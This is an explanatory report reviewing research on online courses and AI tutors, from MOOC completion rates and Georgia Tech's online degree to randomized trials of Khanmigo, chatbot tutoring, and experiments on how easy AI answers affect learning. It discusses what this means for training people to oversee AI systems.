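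Planning exercises made students more active for the first few weeks but did not raise the share who finished. Asking students to connect the course with their own values did raise completion in developing countries, but only in courses where those students had been finishing less often than others. On average, the effects were about a tenth as large as in the earlier trials. Promising results from a few hundred keen users of an AI tutor could shrink in the same way when millions of people have access to it. An AI tutor, unlike a single survey at the start of a course, could repeat such exercises every day and adapt them to the learner, but Kizilcec and colleagues found little evidence that machine learning could predict which exercise would help which student.

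### Georgia Tech's online master's degree

By 2018 providers of free courses were moving towards paid ones. In May of that year edX began charging for parts of its courses, as Coursera and Udacity, another large provider, had already done. In October it became the last major provider to announce online master's degrees. The first such degree, a master's in computer science that Udacity launched with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), admitted its first students in January 2014. More than 50 similar programmes existed by 2022.

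In *Meet Me in the Middle*, Joyner (2022) followed all 23,835 people who enrolled in Georgia Tech's programme from its start until summer 2021. Of these, 68% had either graduated or were still studying. That figure overstates retention, because recent entrants had had little time to drop out. In every intake from 2014 to spring 2019, between 37% and 45% had dropped out. Students completed 71% of the individual courses they started if a pass means at least a B, and 76% if it means at least a D. The comparable figure for Harvard and MIT's open courses was 3% to 6%.

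The teaching was similar, with recorded material that students worked through on their own schedule, but the program differed in nearly every other way. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and some academic background in computer science, and had to send transcripts and letters of recommendation. The university accepted about three quarters of them. To stay, they had to earn at least a B in two foundational courses within a year. Assignments had deadlines, people marked much of the work, and students who skipped two terms in a row had to reapply. The degree cost between $6,900 and $8,400, compared with $21,000 to $40,000 on campus, and carried the same accreditation.

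Most students who left did so early. Of the dropouts, 45% had never earned a B or better in any course, and only 7% had reached the halfway point. Among students who had passed two courses, 84.5% had graduated or were still enrolled. An early hurdle like passing two courses takes students a few months and identifies those who are likely to continue.

Joyner suggests three reasons why students persisted more than those in open courses: the degree was worth more than a certificate, admission screened out people who weren't ready or committed, and the fee put off people who weren't serious. His data can't separate the effects of these three. The campus version of the degree, which accepted only about 15% of applicants, kept more of its students. When Georgia Tech taught the same course online and on campus in the same term, an average of 14.4% of online students and 5.7% of campus students withdrew.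 Joyner warns against judging online teaching by this difference, because the two programmes draw different students and an online student who withdraws can try again within months.

The evidence on deadlines alone is better. Lu, Bradlow and Hutchinson (2024), in *More Likely to Pay but Less Engaged*, studied over 67,000 users of an online marketing course before and after the platform switched from releasing material weekly to releasing it all at once. After the switch, users were more likely to pay but less engaged. The people who joined before and after may have differed, but the result gives a commercial reason to doubt that companies will impose the structure that keeps students working. An AI tutor is available at any hour and the learner usually has to start each session, so by default it has even less of a schedule than an on-demand course.

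Joyner cites research showing that Georgia Tech's degree reached students who would not otherwise have pursued graduate education, so it did more than give a credential to people who would have become experts anyway. The students were mostly working professionals in their thirties who took about three years to finish. Their subject, computer science, is one of the fields in which overseers of AI need training. But applicants already had a degree, so we can learn from the program how to keep people in the last stage of a long education, but little about how to get them through the earlier stages.

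### Low rates and large numbers

Many people who build or study open courses think completion rates are the wrong measure. Ahearn, an instructional designer, argued in EdSurge in 2018 that an open course is more like a podcast or a newspaper than a college seminar, because people sign up, take the part they need and leave. Ahearn cited a Columbia University study in which only 35% of those starting a certificate programme meant to earn the certificate, and pointed out that only 40% of people finish a podcast episode, even though episodes last an hour at most.

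This is a fair defence of the courses. An experienced radiologist who watches only two lectures on how AI systems fail may have learned all they needed. The defence gives less support to the idea that free teaching will produce new experts, because nobody acquires a radiologist's judgment by sampling lectures. It also doesn't explain why about 85% of the people who meant to finish in 2017–18 did not. That figure covers only people who answered a survey, and Evans and colleagues found in one course that students who completed such a survey were about three times as likely to earn a certificate as those who didn't. The completion rate among everyone who meant to finish was therefore probably even lower.

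A better reply is that counts matter more than rates. The 3.13% rate meant 30,650 passes in one year at two universities, and the total over the five years from 2013 to 2018 was about 293,000. If society needs a few thousand more people who can check AI systems in some field, it doesn't matter how many others registered and dropped out, since an extra registrant costs almost nothing. On this view, Georgia Tech's rate is higher partly because it turned people away. Its programme had produced roughly 5,700 graduates by summer 2021, a large number for one department but far below Harvard and MIT's totals.

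The two totals measure very different amounts of learning, though. Georgia Tech's graduates had each passed about ten graduate courses, while a pass on edX was for a single course, which takes about 29 hours on average by Ahearn's figure for open courses. The 5.63 million learners in Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's data spent a total of just over 48 million hours on the courses, an average of about eight and a half hours each. How much expertise this produced depends on how the hours were distributed. If a few thousand people had each studied for several thousand hours, they could have become highly skilled, but if everyone had studied for eight and a half hours, no one would have become an expert. The actual distribution was in between, and the low rate at which learners came back suggests that it was closer to even.

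The best evidence for the optimists is that about 250,000 people who had joined in earlier years registered for another course in 2017–18, including some 52,000 who had first signed up four years before. Many of them already had degrees, and registering doesn't mean they finished. But they came back even though the courses could not answer their questions or detect when they were stuck. If AI tutors could get a tenth of such a group through several years of hard study, the courses of just two universities would produce 25,000 well-trained people.

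Whether better tutors can help more students finish these courses depends on why students stopped. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente called the history of MOOCs a "cautionary tale" for the next promised technology, and named artificial intelligence as a candidate. They argued that struggling students are helped most by other people, such as advisers, tutors and fellow students, and that this support costs money. An AI tutor is meant to provide the tutoring for almost nothing. But it can only help people who open it, and half of edX's registrants never opened the course they had chosen.

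## An AI tutor in Tennessee schools, and programmes where pupils did use one

Schools can avoid the problem of unopened courses by timetabling the work. From 2024 to 2026, 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, did this with Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. Pupils learned slightly more mathematics than they otherwise would have, but they rarely talked to the tutor, and it probably contributed little to the gain.

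### How the trial worked

Hamilton County runs extra mathematics sessions for pupils in grades 6 to 8, roughly ages 11 to 14, who have fallen behind. The pupils meet daily for 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight, with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

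Khan Academy used each pupil's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level, and pupils could open a chat with Khanmigo in one click. Khanmigo gave hints and asked guiding questions but withheld answers, because tools that give answers can lower pupils' scores in later exams taken without AI.

All the pupils took the same mathematics test three times a year. Assignment to Khanmigo raised scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up two or three places in a class of 100. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. These figures are imprecise because only 53 grades were in the random draw. If the programme had no effect, the chance of an average gain per term as large as the one observed would be 4% or 5%, depending on the method.

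The researchers kept pupils in the sample after they had improved enough to leave the sessions, and by the last term these pupils made up about 40% of it. Allowing for this, they estimate that a full year of participation in the second year produced a gain of 0.14 SD. That figure is too high if the pupils who left kept benefiting from the sessions. The gain is still a good return on about $15 per pupil, which covered only the licence because the schools were already staffing the sessions. Intensive human tutoring produces larger gains, of 0.2 to 0.4 SD, but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

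### What pupils asked Khanmigo

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to their exercise records. 96% of the pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

The pupils sent 94,485 messages during exercises that year, and 14.5% of them contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. That comes to about 24 such messages per pupil, or roughly one for every two days of practice. The largest group, 39.4%, were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which may simply be how children respond to a tutor that keeps asking them. Another 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 12.6% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. The remaining 9.3%, including a request for an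 essay on the history of pizza, had nothing to do with the exercise.

This low use is one reason the researchers doubt that the tutor caused the gain. Another is that practice on Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains without an AI tutor. In Tennessee, pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of the same platform without Khanmigo, by Taryn Eames and colleagues, found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 in the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently.

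Oreopoulos and Low also compared pupils within the Khanmigo grades. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not, once the researchers adjusted for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence, because if Khanmigo worked by helping pupils master skills, the adjustment would hide its contribution. The chosen grades got the exercises and Khanmigo together, so the trial can't rule out some benefit from the tutor, but it provides no evidence of one.

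The result fits poorly with Karpathy's theory of badly pitched material. The software matched exercises to each pupil, and in the second year pupils who were still in the sessions practised for about 45 minutes a week. They did the compulsory exercises but mostly skipped the optional conversation.

### Khan's admission and the redesign

In 2023 Salman Khan predicted that AI would bring perhaps the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. In April 2026 he told the education news site Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo "was a non-event" (the interview was republished in the Miami Herald as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students aren't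 good at asking questions. That month Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reported that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engaged with it. Tennessee's 96% was unusually high by comparison, presumably because pupils there were already using the software every week.

When the trial came out in August, Khan emphasised the 0.14 SD in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He described it as a comparison of the pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low deliberately avoided that comparison because pupils leave the sessions when they improve, so counting only those who stayed would leave out the pupils an effective programme had helped most. They calculated 0.14 by taking the estimate for everyone and scaling it up. But Khan was right that many pupils in the comparison group were using rival software, which makes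 the trial a harder test than a comparison with no technology.

Khan accepted that pupils had made little use of the tutor, and partly blamed its design, which relied on them to open it. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he denied that admitting this meant he was giving up on the work. Khan Academy has since rebuilt the product so that Khanmigo guides pupils through assignments and offers help as they work. All its partner school districts are due to use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

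The trial included a small test of this idea. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent a message, either overall or after a mistake. Pupils still had to type something to use the chat, and the full redesign goes much further. Khan Academy has mentioned "promising early findings" on whether pupils can solve the next problem on their own, but has given no figures.

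The best evidence on a tutor that starts the conversation comes from *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an August 2026 paper by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues on another experiment in the same district. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils used the researchers' practice programme, and a randomly chosen group also got an AI chatbot. The chatbot appeared without pupils having to ask for it, according to an August 2026 Chalkbeat newsletter. Pupils who had it worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a test without AI a week later, they did slightly better than the others. The gains were clearest among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, and mainly on the material they had practised, but even these gains were only marginally significant. Having the tutor start the conversation seems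 to get pupils to use it, but the lasting benefit so far is small.

### Which pupils use an AI tutor

Younger children in two other school districts used an AI tutor even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, studied a reading tutor with 355 elementary pupils, more than 80% of them from poor families. Pupils were supposed to have two half-hour sessions a week, after school in one district and during the school day in the other. The researchers randomly assigned them to work either alone or in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

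| | After-school programme | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The averages include pupils who never logged on. Helpers did not increase the share of pupils who ever used the tutor, and reading scores did not improve. Lead author Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*) that this doesn't mean AI tutoring fails, because pupils didn't use the tutor nearly enough to find out.

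Children's reluctance may not be the main reason for the low use. In weeks when pupils working alone did use the tutor, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other, but they had only about four such weeks on average in programmes that ran for 14 to 31 weeks. Six-year-olds don't decide their own schedules, and Robinson suggested that teachers may have directed pupils to other activities. Use also varied widely between schools. In one, pupils working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, far more than pupils with helpers did almost anywhere else, although that figure comes from only 13 children.

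Among pupils working alone, those who used the tutor were more likely to be high achievers already and less likely to receive special education. Uptake was again stratified, even though every pupil was supposed to take part. This may be partly because teachers sensibly gave pupils with special needs other work. But a simple comparison of users with non-users would still have overstated the tutor's benefit.

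That problem affects much of the evidence that companies and school systems cite. Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, reports on a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI reading tutor. Pupils at risk of falling behind who used Amira did better than similar pupils who did not. But only 249 of 8,036 such pupils (3%) used it for the recommended time, about the same as the completion rate on edX. Those 249 may well have had unusually keen parents or teachers, and this selection effect could explain the result.

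Stronger pupils may also learn more from each hour. Eames and colleagues found that weaker pupils gained less per hour on Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between weaker and stronger pupils in the Tennessee trial. However, all of those pupils were in remedial sessions, and the trial could have detected only large differences.

### Larger gains in India, Nigeria and at Harvard

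The most impressive results for Khan Academy come from an experiment without an AI tutor. In 2023–24, government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had free access to the platform, training for teachers, awards for keen schools and a technical helpline. Only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils used it at least once that year. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (2026), Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal then randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to receive a "lab-in-charge", a part-time worker whose only job was to make sure that pupils practised.

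These supervisors ran two sessions a week for each class in grades 6 to 8. They followed up on internet and power failures, taught pupils to use the tablets, assigned them exercises and stopped them from playing games. Pupils who practised consistently could win medals and earphones. Over 31 weeks, pupils in these schools averaged 47.4 minutes of practice a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in schools that had the same software but no supervisor.

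Mathematics scores rose by 0.44 SD. That figure leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test, four of which had also dropped out of the programme. With those schools included, the gain was 0.33 SD. More than half of enrolled pupils did not take both tests, and one of the three researchers works for Khan Academy. Even a gain of 0.33 SD is as large as the gain from good human tutoring. The programme cost $14 per pupil, though in a country with low wages. Pupils in the top third on the first test gained 0.52 SD, those in the middle third 0.41 and those in the bottom third 0.38, but chance could explain the differences.

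Extra practice time can't fully explain the difference from Tennessee. Dividing the 0.44 SD effect by the extra hours of practice gives about 0.02 SD per hour, roughly three times the Tennessee figure. The supervisors may have made each hour more productive, since pupils in their schools mastered more skills per hour than pupils elsewhere. It was also easier to outperform the comparison group in India, because fewer pupils there were using other good software instead.

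In Nigeria, pupils did talk to an AI system, and for much longer. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks to pupils who were typically 15. They worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each session covered a curriculum topic and began with a prompt from the teacher telling the chatbot to act as a tutor. Pupils then continued the conversation while the teacher walked round and kept them on task.

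About half the eligible pupils had asked to join, and a lottery decided which of them got a place. The offer of a place raised English scores by 0.24 SD on the programme's own test and by 0.21 SD on the school's ordinary end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. However, the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra sessions, so the gains may have come from the chatbot or from up to 18 more hours of English. In addition, 36% of the pupils offered a place and 50% of the others missed the programme's test. The gain on that test remained after statistical corrections for the missing scores, but its size is less certain because of them.

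Pupils with better earlier exam results gained more, as did pupils from richer families. Some of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. Stronger pupils also attended more often. Girls gained more than boys, although this may be due to one low-scoring girls' school. De Simone and colleagues project that a full school year of sessions would add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD, assuming every session helps as much as the last. Six weeks of data are a poor basis for expecting even the lower figure, which is three times the 0.4 SD at the top of the range for intensive human tutoring.

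A 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor with Harvard undergraduates, who were probably the strongest students in any of these studies. Each student had one physics lesson in a well-designed class built around active exercises and another with an AI tutor made for the course, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test taken straight afterwards. This was a harder comparison than the one in Nigeria, because the alternative was good teaching rather than no extra teaching. But the trial covered only two lessons, and an immediate test can't show how much the students remembered later.

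### Set hours, supervision and a reason to start talking

All of these successful programmes gave learners a set time and a set task. In India a supervisor assigned exercises in timetabled sessions, and in Nigeria a teacher supplied the first message. At Harvard the tutor replaced a class. The pattern was similar in Ghana, where Owen Henkel and colleagues studied pupils who used an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in two school sessions a week. Those pupils gained about 0.36 standard deviations, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

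The Tennessee schools provided time and an adult, but nothing required pupils to start a conversation with the tutor. Pupils got plenty of practice but little tutoring, which suggests that they need a separate prompt to do each. The elementary pupils in Robinson's study also had time set aside, yet in most weeks they did not log on, and the researchers don't know why. Having helpers there to encourage the children increased the minutes of use but not the share of pupils who ever used the tutor.

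The best evidence for supervision comes from India, where researchers varied the supervision but kept the software the same. The supervisors also brought prizes, working internet connections and much else, so nobody can say which part mattered most. Maintaining the effect may also take constant work. When Mindspark, another Indian learning programme, cut back its supervisors in its third year, use fell by about half and recovered only after months of close monitoring.

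Harvard's students needed less supervision. De Simone and colleagues say the students used the tutor at home, so nobody was there to keep them on task. Highly motivated students with a deadline and a well-designed lesson may not need an adult in the room.

### From schoolchildren to adult learners

Most of these pupils were children studying a compulsory subject, and those in Tennessee had already fallen behind in it, whereas an adult learning to audit medical software has chosen the subject and may want a job that uses it. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that for a keen student who wants a good tutor, the technology is already "ready to go". A geometry teacher in Indiana, quoted in the Miami Herald, stopped using Khanmigo in class, but a few of the most advanced pupils did use AI to learn new topics. Even in Tennessee's remedial sessions, the most active tenth of pupils messaged Khanmigo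 on more than 70% of their practice days, and that tenth matters more to the supply of overseers than the median pupil does.

However, adults do not reliably use a tutor just because it is available. MPT Solutions' blog post *The AI Tutor Everyone Builds Is the One Students Ignore* (2026) describes a pilot at Dartmouth College in which 151 statistics students mostly ignored a chatbot built into their course platform. One course with no comparison group is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the records of open university courses. Most adults who study independently have no teacher or timetable, so in that respect they are worse off than the pupils in Tennessee.

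They may also share the difficulty DiCerbo noticed. To ask a tutor a useful question, a learner has to know roughly what they don't understand, and beginners often can't tell. People who already know the field can, which may partly explain why stronger pupils tend to get more from these tools. If so, an AI tutor will probably be better at teaching an experienced radiologist how diagnostic software fails than at turning a beginner into a radiologist. That would add overseers fairly quickly, but only from among people who had acquired their expertise in other ways.

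The pupils were tested without AI, which gives the kind of evidence that matters for oversight. But Tennessee's pupils averaged only about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the second year, and India's only about 25 hours over the whole experiment. Training an expert takes thousands of hours, and an average gain on a school test doesn't show whether a tutor would keep someone learning for that long.

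## Learning while the same AI will give the answer

Khanmigo gave hints and withheld answers, but most chatbots will give both. A stuck learner can ask for an explanation or for the finished solution, which can substitute for learning, and both are free. Several experiments have separated the two uses by letting people practise with an AI system, then taking it away and testing what they can do alone.

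### Turkish pupils with answers and with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from autumn 2023 that tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic that the class had already covered, and pupils then practised it. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise with a plain version that worked like ChatGPT, a version instructed to give hints, or no AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. The researchers repeated this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice on each.

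Pupils with plain GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on the test. Pupils with a version that gave hints did 127% better in practice than pupils without AI, and about the same on the test.

The hint version used the same model with different instructions, so any company could copy it cheaply. Its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils who practised on their own, but as KQED pointed out, they learned no more. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked the pupils without AI last, yet no group did better than them on the test. Fan (2026) adds in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that finding no detectable loss suggests hints can prevent the harm, but doesn't establish it.

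### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults with a professional reason to learn had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had asked them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone the same $150.

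Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The researchers describe the AI group as scoring 17% lower, meaning 17 percentage points, but the raw difference in their paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is 15 percentage points. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

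The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Anyone who checks AI-written code needs this skill. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
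|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Took its code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The first twelve people averaged about 33% and the other twelve about 69%. People chose how they used the AI, so this difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Better or more curious programmers may prefer to ask about concepts, and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also small, and the researchers defined them after watching what people did.

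The split shows that some people can use an AI assistant and still learn the material, but it doesn't show that the second twelve learned more with AI than they would have without it. Their 69% is close to the average for everyone who worked alone, and the better half of that group must have scored above that average. To find out whether the style of use made the difference, researchers would have to assign it at random.

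Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings, but nobody is checking on someone who studies alone at home.

### Fractions after the help disappears

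*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so that typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of those, compared with 74% for the comparison group. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%, although a wrong answer carried no penalty.

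These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could solve three without being able to do fractions. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained but only 74% of the comparison group, so the comparison group had lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap shrank, with the AI group at 71% and the comparison group at 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost their AI help answered 76% of questions correctly, and the others answered 89% correctly.

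Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. All the groups had done about equally well on the opening test, so differences in ability are a less likely explanation here than they are for Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

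Selection still played a part. The remaining 37 people, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89%, while the comparison group, who had practised in much the same way, solved 77%. People who ignore an available answer are probably more interested or more careful to begin with, and three easy fraction problems would not detect that difference.

### A help button for chess players

Chess club members generally want to improve, while people paid a few dollars to do fractions may not care whether they learn. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave club players a more realistic choice. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 players had each trained for at least a year, and that about half were 18 or younger. For 12 weeks they practised at home against a chess program matched to their level, alongside their usual coaching.

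Both groups got the same automatic help. At certain critical positions, the platform told players that there was a best move but not what it was. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, confirms that the button was the only difference between the groups.

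Players without a button for AI help improved by 64%, and players with it improved by 30%, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge. Players with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made their wins less satisfying. The gap between the two groups remained when the researchers tested them again some weeks after the training.

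Players knew that using the button was limiting what they learned. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one told the researchers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. When asked what kind of training they would like in future, 40% of the group with the button chose to have no tips, the most popular choice. Strong players overused the button as much as weak ones. The button held back players less if they had spent more hours on chess before the trial, but even they learned less than similar players without it.

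This is evidence against the idea that keen learners will manage a free tutor sensibly. But both groups improved more than club members who took no part, so training with the button may have been better than no extra training. That comparison wasn't randomised, and keener players may have joined. The trial shows that rationed help was better than unlimited help, but it can't show whether rationed help was better than none, because no group practised without tips.

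### Charging for help, and making people wait

If unlimited free help is the problem, a small price might solve it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 124 American graduates who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. People first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles for which two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned 15 cents, and a request cost about 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in the other.

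People who paid the lower price asked for help 6.67 times on average, and those who paid the higher price 3.33 times. The researchers measured skill by how many objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last stages, that number rose by 1.95 for people who never had access to help, 1.66 for those who paid the higher price and 1.32 for those who paid the lower price.

The order is what we would expect if cheap help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. To call the differences significant, Wu and colleagues had to use a lenient threshold and count only differences in the direction they expected. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

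The number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they learned, but the time they spent on a puzzle before asking predicted it slightly. More persistent people may simply have waited longer. Of the 82 people with access to help, 33 never asked for it. A price above zero, a bonus for solving puzzles and an upcoming test may have been enough to deter them.

Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many hints they can have. The chess trial tested neither. In one experiment, students with free access to an AI tutor learned more than students with restricted access, according to a research blog's summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. The restricted group sent bursts of questions as soon as they gained access, which seems to have disrupted their studying. Those with free access asked shorter questions more often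 as their understanding grew. Free access mainly helped students who knew little of the subject and those less prone to procrastination and distraction.

The two results may differ because the AI could do more of the learner's work in chess than in reading. A chess button gives the player the exact move the exercise was meant to make them find. A tutor that explains a text can save students some reading, but they still have to understand the explanation. If this accounts for the difference, rationing matters most in tasks with a short, definite answer, such as mathematics exercises and many programming tasks.

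### Why the effort matters

Learning researchers call obstacles "desirable difficulties" when they make practice slower and less pleasant but make its results last longer. Fan lists three kinds of work that people experience as struggle: recalling what they know, monitoring whether an attempt is succeeding, and correcting errors. A programmer whose code crashes has to do all three. They recall what each part should do, guess which part failed, test the guess, and often find it was wrong. Someone who pastes the error into a chatbot gets working code without making a guess. They may understand the correction when they read it and still be unable to find the next fault.

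Seeing the answer is not harmful in itself. In the chess trial, both groups saw the best move after missing it at a critical position. Liu and colleagues also showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer. The groups differed in whether they could get the answer before trying. Learners who try first can compare the solution with their own reasoning and see where they went wrong, which they can't do if they see the solution first.

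The chess results also suggest when effort matters most. Asking for help reduced learning most on positions that were difficult for a player but within reach. It had little effect on easy positions, where there was nothing to learn, or on very hard ones, where the player would probably have learned nothing alone. A tutor that knew each learner's level could therefore give answers freely on easy and very hard problems, and hold back on those in between.

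*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes an old problem in education research called the assistance dilemma, in which too much support removes the practice but too little can leave learners stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when they received instructions on what to change as when they received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often couldn't act on the reflective prompts, so a tutor that only asks questions may fail them too.

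Easy answers may also reduce people's willingness to keep trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get solutions in seconds start to feel that ordinary work takes too long, and never find out what they could have managed alone. Their evidence on giving up is mixed, but the chess players with a help button practised less. This complicates Karpathy's hope that better-pitched help will stop people from quitting, because help that prevents frustration today could make the next difficult problem feel worse.

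One way to keep learners making an effort is to have them do the task and have the AI assess it. Fan reports a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most measures, about three times the usual gain from human tutoring, though the skill was narrow and they had just practised it.

Chatbot companies also offer modes designed for learning, including Anthropic's own and ChatGPT's Study Mode. But a student who wants the answer can leave the mode or open another chatbot. According to Fan, Anthropic classified 574,740 student conversations with Claude and found that in nearly half, students gave instructions and received output with minimal engagement. Some of those students may have been saving time on things they already knew, so the figure doesn't measure lost learning. It does suggest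 that many people won't choose the slower option unless a teacher or an exam gives them a reason to.

### Trials in which people learned more with AI

Access to answers does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool, and the other half could use only traditional resources. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had studied without AI scored about 1 standard deviation higher than before the session, and those who had studied with it improved by roughly a quarter more than that. The AI group still had an advantage a week later, though a smaller one.

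Some of that advantage may have come from cheating, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the estimate to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them. Fan adds that the gains went mainly to students who had used AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to AI. Like the programmers, these students chose for themselves how to use AI.

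Medical novices learned from AI too. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), novices looked for lung cancer in CT scans. The AI gave a probability of cancer and usually pointed out features of the scan, but the novices had to make the diagnosis. In the first experiment, those who trained with AI and then worked alone were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for those who never had AI. In the second, novices who used AI for 15 cases were about 10 percentage points more accurate on the next 15, which they diagnosed alone.

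Recognising a tumour may be easier to learn this way than solving an equation, because beginners need to see many examples and each scan the AI labels is another one, usually labelled correctly. However, the group who trained with AI in the first experiment improved by raising fewer false alarms, and probably missed slightly more cancers. An overseer who checks scans that an AI has passed as clear needs to miss fewer. In the second experiment, the novices who had practised with AI missed fewer cancers as well.

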